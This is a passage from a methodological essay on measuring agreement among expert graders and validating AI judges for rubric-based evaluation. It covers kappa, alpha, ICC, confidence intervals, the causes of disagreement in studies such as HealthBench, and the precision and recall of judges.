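where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For De, one puts all the labels from both experts into a single pool and asks how often two labels drawn from it would differ. The pool for the first sample has 175 passes and 25 fails, so De = 2 × (175/200) × (25/199) = 0.220. Do is 0.15, which gives an alpha of 1 − 0.15/0.220 = 0.32. For the balanced sample, alpha is 0.70. James calls the two measures mathematically equivalent for two annotators with no missing labels. They are very close but not identical, because alpha pools the experts' labels and includes a small correction for sample size.

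Alpha is more flexible. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) shows how to calculate it for any number of experts, with missing labels, and on scales where some disagreements are larger than others. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* calculates it for all of these scales. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) recommends Cohen's kappa for two fixed experts who both label every item, and Fleiss' kappa for three or more experts when every item has the same number of labels, even if the experts rotate. Only alpha works if some labels are missing or the number of experts varies from item to item.

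For ordered grades, such as 1 to 5, plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance).

With linear weights, a four-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, and with quadratic weights it counts sixteen times as much. Linear weights make sense if each extra point of disagreement matters equally, and quadratic weights if small gaps are harmless and large ones are serious. For three or more experts, the ordinal version of alpha also counts larger disagreements more heavily. Caban suggests reporting unweighted Fleiss' kappa alongside alpha. If kappa is much lower than alpha, most disagreements are small.

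For numerical scores, such as marks out of 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Different versions of it can give very different results. Suppose one marker gives five essays 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and another gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The consistency version ignores the constant gap and gives 1.00. The absolute-agreement version, written ICC(2,1) or ICC(A,1), counts the gap as error and gives 0.56. Evaluators who only want to rank AI models can use the consistency version if every marker scores every model. If a product must score at least 5 to be released, they need absolute agreement. They also have to choose between measuring the reliability of one marker's score and that of the panel's average, which is usually more reliable.

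The team should calculate agreement separately for each criterion, whichever measure it uses. In *NewsBench*, alpha on the held-out sets was 0.83 for the type of source, 0.72 for neutrality, 0.69 for state control, 0.65 for the direction of political lean and 0.39 for factual claims. The average, 0.66, would not show that the specialists agreed much less about which claims were false. Averages can also be misleading when researchers compare AI judges with people. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.66 between three AI judges and the human consensus on answers to users with signs of psychosis, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

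### Why rare failures lower kappa

The two samples of 100 answers could have come from the same experts working equally carefully. If each expert mislabels about 8% of good answers and 8% of bad ones, and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 85% of answers in any sample.

If 95 of 100 answers are good and 5 are bad, each expert wrongly fails about 8 good answers and correctly fails 4 or 5 bad ones. Most of the "fail" labels are therefore mistakes, and because the experts make their mistakes on different answers, few of these labels match. In the balanced sample, each expert wrongly fails about 4 good answers and correctly fails about 46 bad ones, so most of the "fail" labels are right and do match. The same error rate gives these values of kappa:

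| True share of failures | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 85% | 0.31 |
| 10% | 85% | 0.46 |
| 20% | 85% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 |

Oversampling failures from 5% to 20% thus nearly doubles kappa without any change in the experts or the rubric. The higher figure estimates how well experts can tell passes from failures when they see plenty of both, which is still a fair test of the rubric's wording. The figure from a random sample estimates how far to trust one expert's labels on answers as they normally arrive. A team that oversamples should report the share of failures in its sample and, if possible, also estimate agreement at the natural rate by weighting each type of answer by how often it normally occurs.

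Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Kappa was −0.11, slightly worse than chance, because almost all the ratings were the same. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the best of 21 AI judges matched the reference labels on 84.9% of cases in one benchmark, with a kappa of only 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to balanced labels, but the two figures imply a chance agreement of 69%, and balanced labels would produce at most 50%.

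*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because the labels in its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It instead reports raw agreement, PABAK (for two labels, twice the raw agreement minus 1) and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. PABAK is 0.70 for both samples above. AC1 is 0.81 for the sample with rare failures and 0.70 for the balanced one, whereas kappa is higher for the balanced one.

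That result would mislead anyone interested in failures. In the sample with rare failures, the two experts gave 25 "fail" labels in total, and only 10 of them went to answers that both experts failed. So when one expert fails an answer, the other agrees 40% of the time, compared with 85% in the balanced sample. The low kappa here correctly reflects how unreliable the "fail" labels are, although researchers often call a low kappa with high raw agreement a paradox. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* is right that kappa alone is hard to interpret on skewed data. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of safety judges, has a better solution, which is to report raw agreement beside kappa and alpha. Adding the rate at which experts agree on each label would also help, because readers can understand it without knowing statistics.

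### Confidence intervals and the number of answers

Any agreement figure would have been somewhat different with another sample of answers. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate how much it would vary. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled answers, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa or alpha. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Goldfarb and colleagues used 2,000 draws.

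One of their results shows why alpha should be reported with an interval. They wanted an alpha of at least 0.67, and for the label that marks a news outlet as state-controlled, the experts reached 0.69 on about 150 citations. The interval ran from 0.52 to 0.83, so the data are also compatible with agreement well below the target. The interval is wide partly because few of the outlets were state-controlled. It may still be too narrow, since the team resampled single citations, and citations from the same AI answer may resemble one another. Resampling whole answers, each with all its citations, would allow for this.

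For two equally common labels, a simple formula gives the approximate margin of error. Kappa is then 2Po − 1, so with n answers the margin is

1.96 × 2 × √(Po(1 − Po) / n).

| Answers labelled by two experts | Approximate 95% interval if kappa is 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.48 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 1,800 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

The 30 to 50 examples in the Chrome guide are therefore enough to find obvious flaws in a rubric but not to show that it passes. The guide calls a kappa below about 0.6 poor, up to 0.80 good, and anything higher "almost too good to be true". With 40 examples and an estimate of 0.70, the interval includes values from all three ranges. Intervals are even wider when failures are rare. For the sample of 100 in which the experts agreed on only five failures, the standard large-sample formula gives an interval of 0.05 to 0.58, about twice as wide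 as for the balanced sample.

The number of answers a team needs depends mostly on how far its experts' agreement is from the target. If kappa is 0.80, about 80 answers from a balanced sample put the whole interval above the 0.667 target. If kappa is 0.70, the team would need about 1,800 answers and would probably do better to work on the rubric instead. A sensible plan is to start with 100 to 200 answers per criterion, including enough with the rare label, and to add more only if the interval includes the target. The team should decide beforehand the most it will add, because checking after every batch and stopping at the first good result makes it more likely that the experts pass by chance.

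These intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling answers. Bootstrapping answers labeled by two experts does not show how the result would change with two different experts, even if the original pair labels thousands of answers. With three or more experts, the team can report kappa for each pair, and a wide spread suggests that the result depends on who took part.

### Where the cut-offs come from

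Teams usually compare their result with one of two sets of cut-offs. Krippendorff, writing for researchers who classify texts, advises relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.800, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.800. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed labels for kappa: "fair" above 0.20, "moderate" above 0.40, "substantial" above 0.60 and "almost perfect" above 0.80. They called these divisions arbitrary.

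Neither set of cut-offs is based on how much disagreement a particular use can tolerate. The alpha of 0.69 for state-controlled outlets is "substantial" on the Landis–Koch scale and passes the Chrome guide's minimum of 0.61, but it supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. James reports further criticism of fixed cut-offs, along with a proposal to judge agreement on a task by comparing it with what other groups of annotators achieve when they repeat the task. Conventional cut-offs are still useful in practice because a team that commits to a number in advance can't redefine success after seeing the result.

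Caban, whose paper includes a survey of how AI evaluations report agreement, calls the use of the Landis–Koch scale as a pass mark for AI judges a category error. He proposes minimum values of alpha that depend on the stakes:

| Use of the scores | Minimum alpha |
|---|---|
| Exploring what a system can do | 0.67 |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 |
| Deciding on deployment, compliance or regulatory reports | 0.80 |

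The principle is sound, since a wrong label does more harm when it decides whether a product is released, but the numbers are conventions. The lowest is Krippendorff's, and Caban presents the other two as proposals. The difference between 0.67 and 0.70 is also too small to matter in most studies, because even 400 answers leave a margin of error of ±0.07.

A bigger problem is that the proposal doesn't specify how common failures should be in the sample. On a balanced sample, two experts with independent errors reach 0.80 if each mislabels about 5% of answers. If only 5% of the answers are failures, each can mislabel only about 1%. Dangerous failures are often rare, so the strictest threshold will be hardest to meet where Caban most wants teams to apply it. A team that adopts the 0.80 threshold should also set the share of failures in the sample. Otherwise, the same experts could pass or fail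 depending on the mix of answers.

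## Deciding what to do when experts disagree

Suppose two physicians grade an AI answer that recommends 200 mg of ibuprofen for a sore back. The first marks the criterion "gives safe dosing advice" as met, and the second doesn't. The second may have misread 200 mg as 2,000 mg. She may think "safe" advice has to include a warning about kidney disease. She may have pictured a user who takes blood pressure tablets, which the conversation doesn't mention. Both physicians may want a warning but disagree about whether one vague sentence is enough. Or the second may believe a chatbot should never recommend a dose.

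Experts' labels look the same whatever the cause of their disagreement, so you can't tell the cause from an agreement figure. But the remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting the criterion won't help a physician who misread a number, and training won't persuade one who objects to chatbots giving doses.

### Finding the cause

The experts' written reasons are the best evidence, together with the pattern of splits across cases.

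| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The expert changes the label on seeing the case again | Correct the label, and retrain an expert who slips often |
| Ambiguous rubric | The reasons use the same word in different senses, often on the same criterion | Rewrite or split the criterion |
| Missing context | The reasons assume different facts about the user or situation | Add the facts, or write down what experts should assume |
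| Borderline case | Experts agree on the facts and the wording but differ on whether the answer does enough, and no expert is always the stricter one | Adjudicate, and add the case to the rubric as an example |
| Different professional philosophies | The same experts take the same sides each time, even after discussion | Choose one standard openly, keep several labels, or drop the criterion |

When two experts disagree on a case, the team can first have both relabel it without seeing each other's labels, which catches many careless mistakes. It can then show each expert the other's reason. An expert who then changes a label may have noticed a mistake, but may also be deferring to a senior colleague, so the team should ask why. The team still has to calculate expert consistency from the original labels, because experts will make careless mistakes in future grading too.

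Rewriting works better for some criteria than for others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several meanings, from vague terms, which have a clear meaning but fuzzy boundaries. A definition can settle whether "safe" covers kidney disease but can't easily settle how prominent a warning must be, so a vague criterion needs examples from both sides of the boundary. Goldfarb and colleagues add that persistent disagreement may mean the rating scale divides answers in the wrong places, in which case the team has to change the scale's labels.

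Experts can also agree on every criterion and still disagree about which of two answers is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines rubrics that define each criterion but not what to do when criteria conflict, such as when one answer is safer and the other more concise. It tests a rule under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Answers with identical scores tie, and the grader has to defer the decision when criteria conflict. This prevents graders from choosing their own weights, but it can't make them agree on the criteria. In one collection of human comparisons, replacing raters' own criterion scores with their peers' averages raised disagreement about the winner from 0.6% to 28.8%.

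### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench's physicians split on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer graded on one criterion. To measure where that disagreement comes from, they analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. They used a statistical model to divide the variance in the judgments into a part that depends on the criterion, a part that depends on the physician, and a remainder.

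| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Which physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means few of them were much stricter or more lenient overall than their colleagues. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so retraining a few outliers would have done little to reduce disagreement.

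The 15.8% for criteria mostly reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variance. Their conclusion that better rubrics alone won't do much to raise agreement doesn't follow from this. If all 34 criteria were equally vague, knowing which one a physician was applying would not help predict a split, even if vague wording had caused every split. Disagreement was fairly similar across the seven groups of criteria, ranging from 19% to 30%. To find out how much the wording matters, someone would have to rewrite the criteria and have physicians grade the answers again.

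The remaining 81.8% of the variance includes both disagreement over individual cases and real differences between answers that all physicians would recognize, because the model has no term for the individual case. We can roughly separate the two. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the average squared difference between two physicians' labels is their disagreement rate, which equals twice the variance within a case. A disagreement rate of 0.22 therefore implies a variance of 0.11 within cases, out of a total of 0.18. Subtracting the 0.004 for general strictness leaves about 0.106 for disagreement over individual cases. The remainder is about 0.147 (81.8% of 0.18), so roughly 72% of it is disagreement and 28% is real differences between answers.

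Physicians may disagree because they hold stable but different views of a case, or because one of them would have decided differently on another day. Nobody can separate these causes in HealthBench, because each physician graded a case only once. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, and for one borderline diagnosis they agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Physicians grading chatbots may be more or less consistent than that.

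A team can measure how much disagreement comes from experts' own inconsistency by giving them some of the same cases again after a few weeks. If experts reverse their own labels on 10% of cases and two experts disagree on 22%, about 45% of the disagreement (10/22) comes from this inconsistency. Clearer procedures or repeated labels would reduce that part. The rest reflects differences between experts, which need discussion or a decision about the standard.

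The most useful finding concerns missing information. Physicians had separately tagged some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and these tags covered 8,526 of the graded cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

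Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, roughly doubling the rate. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should include that uncertainty.

This matters more in practice than Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. They play it down because the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but if filling the gaps brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, overall disagreement in these cases would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, or by almost a third. However, nobody supplied the missing facts and asked physicians to regrade the same answers. The study compared different conversations, and those with missing information may have been harder to grade for other reasons.

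Adding context can also spoil a test. Evaluators leave a fact out of some medical conversations to see whether the AI will ask for it, and they can't measure that if the fact is supplied. The missing fact then belongs in the rubric, along with how a good answer should handle it.

The evidence on borderline cases is weaker. Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality, but this is partly because the study measured quality from the same physicians' labels. Simple features of the text, such as length, predicted disagreement only slightly better than guessing, and a more sophisticated analysis of the full text did no better than guessing. A team therefore can't rely on software to pick out the contentious cases and send only those to a second expert.

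### When experts hold different professional philosophies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that experts sometimes disagree on principle. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages on eight factors, each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). They first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing the scale, and they didn't know which of four AI models had written each answer. The ICC for a single psychiatrist's scores was between 0.087 and 0.295, below the conventional minimum of 0.40.

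| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Average score from psychiatrists A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32, 3.94, 4.73 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 |

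The psychiatrists disagreed especially widely about suicide and self-harm, which accounted for seven of the ten most disputed answers. The average deviation between psychiatrists was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for answers about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although the average deviation was slightly higher for answers about hallucinations than for either.

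In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about encouraging the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. C stressed cultural context and wanted the AI to be explicit about its limits.

These priorities led to very different scores for boundaries. C gave 92% of the answers a 2, because C would give a high score only if the AI explicitly reminded the user that it wasn't a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A scored 4.

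A negative alpha means that scores for the same answer differed more than scores drawn at random from the whole pool. A constant gap between psychiatrists explains this better than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation, which is that one psychiatrist scored high where others scored low. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they differ on every answer, while two scores drawn at random from the pool differ only half the time. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists tended weakly to rank the answers in the same order.

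Jafari and colleagues argue that this disagreement came from differing values, not confusion about the rubric. The interviews support them, but the rubric probably contributed. Its description of a score of 2 lists "No disclaimer" and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. An answer that recommends a therapist, diagnoses nothing and never mentions that it comes from an AI fits half of each description.

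The team could have split this factor into two yes-or-no criteria, one for whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and one for whether it recommends professional help where needed. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more on both. They would still have disagreed about whether an answer without a disclaimer is acceptable, but someone could have settled that policy question once, instead of leaving the disagreement hidden in 360 scores.

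The study also can't show that the three philosophies are typical of psychiatry, since only one person represented each. Several psychiatrists of each orientation would have to rate the answers, to see whether those who share an orientation agree. Part of the evidence for C's philosophy rests on a misreading. A harm score of 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores mean that C found the answers less harmful than the other two raters did. Jafari and colleagues took them to mean that C found the answers more harmful, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere.

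### Could a narrow range of scores explain the low ICC?

The ICC can be low simply because the answers are alike. If nearly all the answers are safe, even small disagreements between experts will outweigh the real differences between the answers. The psychiatrists' average harm scores ranged from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5, so the sample probably contained few dangerous answers.

We can estimate how much this matters. For severity of harm, real differences account for 0.186 of the variance and disagreement and error for 0.814. In a sample whose true scores had twice the standard deviation, the real variance would be four times as large. If the psychiatrists disagreed just as much as before, the ICC would be

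4 × 0.186 / (4 × 0.186 + 0.814) = 0.48.

That is no longer "poor" on the scale Jafari and colleagues use. The same change would raise the ICC from 0.295 to 0.63 for active listening, but only from 0.087 to 0.28 for boundaries.

A narrow range therefore plausibly explains part of the low ICC, especially on harm. It can't explain all of it, because raters who use only a small part of the scale tend to give the same score often. In the study of AI legal reasoning described earlier, alpha was near zero but most ratings were within a point of each other. Here, any two psychiatrists gave identical scores only 32–38% of the time across the eight factors. On boundaries, C's scores had a very narrow range, but A spread the same answers across 3, 4 and 5. Adding deliberately bad answers to the sample would have shown whether the psychiatrists could at least agree on those.

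### Items with more than one reasonable label

Experts may also disagree because a case has two defensible labels and the form allows only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. A rater who thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable has to pick one, and people and AI judges may pick differently even when they see the case the same way.

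For example, a set of 100 comments might contain 40 that are clearly toxic, 40 that are clearly harmless, and 20 that could reasonably have either label. People must choose one label for each comment, and they choose "not toxic" for all 20. Judge A labels every clear comment correctly but labels the 20 "toxic", so it agrees with people on 80 comments. Judge B labels the 20 "not toxic" but gets 10 clear comments wrong, so it agrees with people on 90 and looks better. If people had listed every label they considered reasonable, Judge A would have made no errors and Judge B would have made 10.

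Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks that covered properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each judge answered in two formats, choosing a single label in one and listing all reasonable labels in the other. The researchers then picked the best judge according to various measures of agreement with people and checked how well it filtered out bad content and estimated how common that content was. Judges picked on the basis of single labels performed up to 31% worse than those picked by the researchers' method, which uses lists of reasonable labels.

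The people in these datasets had given only one label per item, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the lists of labels each person would have accepted. They varied the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had estimated for the AI judges. For the fluency of news summaries, the judges' probabilities ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, which is good evidence that judges handle doubtful cases differently. It is less certain how much this distorts the choice of judge for a given panel, because that depends on how those experts would fill in their lists.

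*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that on the fluency task one common measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet best estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On another task, the usual measure did rank the best judge first.

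Where possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling experts to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. This differs from the "partially satisfied" grade that caused trouble for Sharma and colleagues, since an answer can clearly meet half of a criterion and leave no doubt about its label. If a "maybe" option isn't practical, experts can list all reasonable labels. They don't have to do this for every case, because in the experiments, collecting both formats for only 100 items worked almost as well as having the lists for everything.

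Lists also have a weakness, because a judge that always accepts both labels is never marked wrong if any overlap counts as agreement. Guerdan and colleagues avoid this by comparing how often people and the judge accept each label, so a judge that accepts everything loses points on the clear cases.

### One adjudicated label or several

A single label is often necessary because a developer either releases a product or doesn't, and a judge that returns "met" or "not met" has to be checked against a definite answer. Adjudication also corrects slips and misread facts, which aren't worth preserving. If the adjudicator writes down a reason, the decision can become a rule that outsiders can criticize.

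Goldfarb and colleagues go further and adjudicate even good-faith disagreements between experts, which they call "reasonable pluralism". They refer such cases to a larger group of experts, who follow the same guidelines, and settle any remaining disagreement by majority vote. This is a fair way to get a label, but unless the team also records the vote, people using the gold set can't tell a case decided by six votes to five from a unanimous one.

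Jafari and colleagues reject adjudication for disagreements like those among their psychiatrists. There may be no correct answer to find. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The experts had already discussed the scale together, and longer discussion might only have produced conformity. To reach agreement, one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible clinical philosophy.

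They also object to averaging, and here their data are convincing. An answer that psychiatrist A scored 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C scored 2 averages 3. In the rubric, a 3 means the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, which neither psychiatrist thought. They recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and storing each approach's scores separately. Developers could then give more weight to the approach that suits a particular product, such as a crisis line, and send the most disputed answers to a person for review.

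Preserving disagreement is expensive, however, because estimating how divided the profession is takes many more than two labels per case. If 80% of physicians would pass an answer, two randomly chosen physicians will split on it 32% of the time. If physicians are evenly divided, two of them will split 50% of the time. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so a split could mean an evenly divided profession or one unusual physician. Even with ten experts per case, an even division would give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

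Keeping several labels also postpones the decision. Someone using the scores to filter content still has to decide whether to block an answer that 30% of experts consider unsafe. That is a choice about acceptable risk, and the people responsible for the product should make it openly instead of leaving it to whoever adjudicates the labels.

A team should store every original label and reason, since this takes almost no effort and lets the team revise its decisions later. When a disagreement comes from a slip, unclear wording or missing facts, the team should replace the conflicting labels with a single corrected one. When experts disagree because their professional philosophies differ, the team can adopt one standard and write it into the rubric, or score the AI models under each standard and report both results.

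### Agreement at the cost of content

Most of these remedies make a rubric more specific, and a team can take that too far. If it replaced "sets appropriate boundaries" with "contains the words 'I am an AI'", experts would agree almost perfectly, and a simple text search could reproduce their decisions. But an answer with those words would meet the new criterion even if it also included advice to stop taking medication.

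*Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested AI agents on open scientific problems, shows how this can happen even with a carefully made rubric. Scientists judged whether each AI-written paper had followed the research direction it was given, and the automated judge matched all 41 of their verdicts. The rubrics did much worse at capturing the scientists' other criticisms, especially subjective ones. One scientist complained that a paper didn't tell a story. In another case, the judge gave credit for comparisons with earlier methods, but the scientist doubted that they explained why the new method took the form it did.

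Filtering out disputed criteria can have a similar effect. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, keeps a criterion only if three AI judges agree on it for all ten reports in a set. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time and the judges' errors are independent. All three will agree on one report with probability 0.95³ + 0.05³ = 0.857, and on all ten with probability 0.857¹⁰, or about 21%. The filter would therefore reject nearly four out of five criteria that the judges apply quite accurately. At 99% accuracy, about 74% would survive, so the filter strongly favours criteria that are almost mechanical. The benchmark then removes any criterion that every report passes or every report fails, since it can't help show which report is better, but this doesn't restore the useful criteria that the first filter rejected.

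Rewriting disputed criteria can also raise agreement without improving accuracy, as *Agreement Without Alignment* found with AI judges. On news summaries, the judges' agreement (alpha) rose by 0.069, while their correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) found in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that merely giving judges the same rubric structure restored 62% of their total agreement. They suspect that judges often rely on shared superficial cues. Neither experiment tested whether human experts respond to rubric changes the same way.

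A narrower criterion may miss part of what matters, but a broad one that experts can't apply consistently doesn't measure it well either. Suppose a broad rating of "good clinical judgment" captures exactly what the team wants but has a reliability of only 0.25. One expert's rating then correlates with true quality at only √0.25 = 0.50. A narrower criterion with a reliability of 0.81 would do better if what it measures correlates with true quality at more than 0.56, because 0.56 × √0.81 is about 0.50.

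This reply depends on how many experts grade each answer. Averaging nine experts' scores raises the broad rating's correlation with true quality to 0.87. To match that, the narrow criterion would have to measure something that correlates with quality at about 0.88. A team with only one grader per answer therefore has good reason to prefer narrow criteria, while a team with a large panel can keep broader ones.

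The team can also check whether its rubric has become too narrow. Before the team revises the rubric, several experts rate the overall quality of a sample of answers without using it, and explain what they liked and disliked. After each revision, the team compares the rubric's scores with those ratings. If experts agree more on the criteria but the total score predicts the overall ratings less well, the revision has removed something important. The experts' explanations will often show what it was. Song and colleagues recommend adding specialist knowledge to rubrics, which may restore some of what was lost in a form that graders can apply consistently. If the team still can't define a quality, such as how well a paper tells a story, it can leave that quality out of the automated score and have several experts rate it on a smaller sample.

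## Testing whether the judge reproduces the experts' decisions

Once the rubric and gold labels are fixed, the team may change only the judge, which includes its instructions, examples, AI model and any rule for combining several models' grades.

### Tuning on one set and testing once on another

When the team splits the gold set into tuning cases and a held-out test set, it should keep all the decisions about one answer on the same side. If an answer has ten criteria and five go to each side, the developers will have studied that answer before they test the judge on it.

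The team can revise the judge as often as it likes using the tuning cases, and it uses the same cases to choose between candidate judges. It then runs only the chosen judge on the test set, and does so only once.

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) followed most of this procedure for *LEXAM*, a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Two authors with doctoral-level legal training wrote the judge's instructions, tried them with GPT-4o on answers from a range of courses, and revised them until they were satisfied, particularly with how heavily the judge penalized mistakes. Three legal experts then scored 50 randomly drawn answers. But the team used these scores both to find which models and combinations did well enough and to report the result for the combination it adopted, so that result probably slightly overstates how well the judge reproduces the experts' scores.

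Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a judge on the same 100 answers, and each version would agree with the experts on 80% of all possible answers. Chance typically moves a version's score on the test set by about four points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, but only about 80% on fresh answers. Versions of one judge usually share many of their mistakes, which makes the gap smaller. If half of the variance from chance is common to all 20, the best version will score about 85% on average. Using 400 test answers would halve the gap.

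Changing gold labels after seeing the judge's decisions does similar damage. Suppose that in a test set of 200 cases, the gold label is wrong in 10% and the judge in 15%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 44 cases, so measured agreement is 78%. The gold label is wrong in 17 of these cases and the judge in 27. If reviewers reread the 44 cases and correct the 17 bad labels, agreement rises to 86.5%. This is slightly above the judge's true accuracy of 85%, because nobody rechecked the three cases in which both were wrong, so they still count as agreement.

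But reviewers won't be this accurate, because the judge usually supplies a fluent explanation for its decision. If they accept the judge's decision in 9 of the 27 cases it got wrong, agreement rises to 91%. A team that suspects errors in its gold labels should have adjudicators review the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, without telling them which label came from the judge. It should then publish the figures from before and after the corrections.

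A report should give the judge's results separately for each criterion. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested AI models on photographs of skin lesions that undergraduates had already described. All the models did well enough to replace a student in describing the lesions' colours, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In another dataset, experts had rated emotional support for queer teenagers on ten questions. Every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other questions, often those that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

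After the test, the team reads the cases the judge got wrong and sorts them by cause. The judge may have misread the answer, applied the criterion too strictly or lacked specialist knowledge. If the team then fixes the problem, the result is a new judge, which needs to be tested on new cases.

### Precision, recall and F1

A criterion also needs separate results for each label, because a judge can be good at recognizing passes and bad at recognizing failures. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's uses of a label that are right, with recall, the share of the cases with that label that it finds:

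F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. A precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.55.

A judge can have a high F1 without catching any bad answers. Suppose experts pass 88 of 100 answers and fail 12. A judge that passes everything has a precision of 0.88 for "pass" and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.88 / 1.88 = 0.94. Its raw agreement with the experts is 88%, but chance agreement is also 88%, so kappa is 0. The table compares this judge with one that finds most of the bad answers.

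| | Judge that passes everything | Judge that finds most failures |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers it passes, out of 88 | 88 | 80 |
| Bad answers it fails, out of 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 89% |
| F1 for "pass" | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| F1 for "fail" | 0 | 0.62 |
| Average of the two (macro F1) | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

A team that reported only raw agreement and F1 for "pass" would have almost no reason to prefer the second judge. If the evaluation is meant to find bad answers, the team should report precision and recall for "fail".

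Precision depends on how common failures are. The second judge finds 75% of the bad answers and wrongly fails about 9% of the good ones. In this sample, 9 of its 17 "fail" labels are right, a precision of 53%. The same judge would have a precision of 89% if half the answers were bad, and 14% if only 2% were. If a team adds extra failures to its test set and they resemble the usual ones, it can expect similar recall on ordinary answers, but it has to recalculate precision for the natural failure rate.

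Recall is calculated from only the cases that truly carry the label, so the estimate is imprecise when there are few of them. If the judge finds 9 of 12 failures, its recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 91%.

### Choosing the reference label

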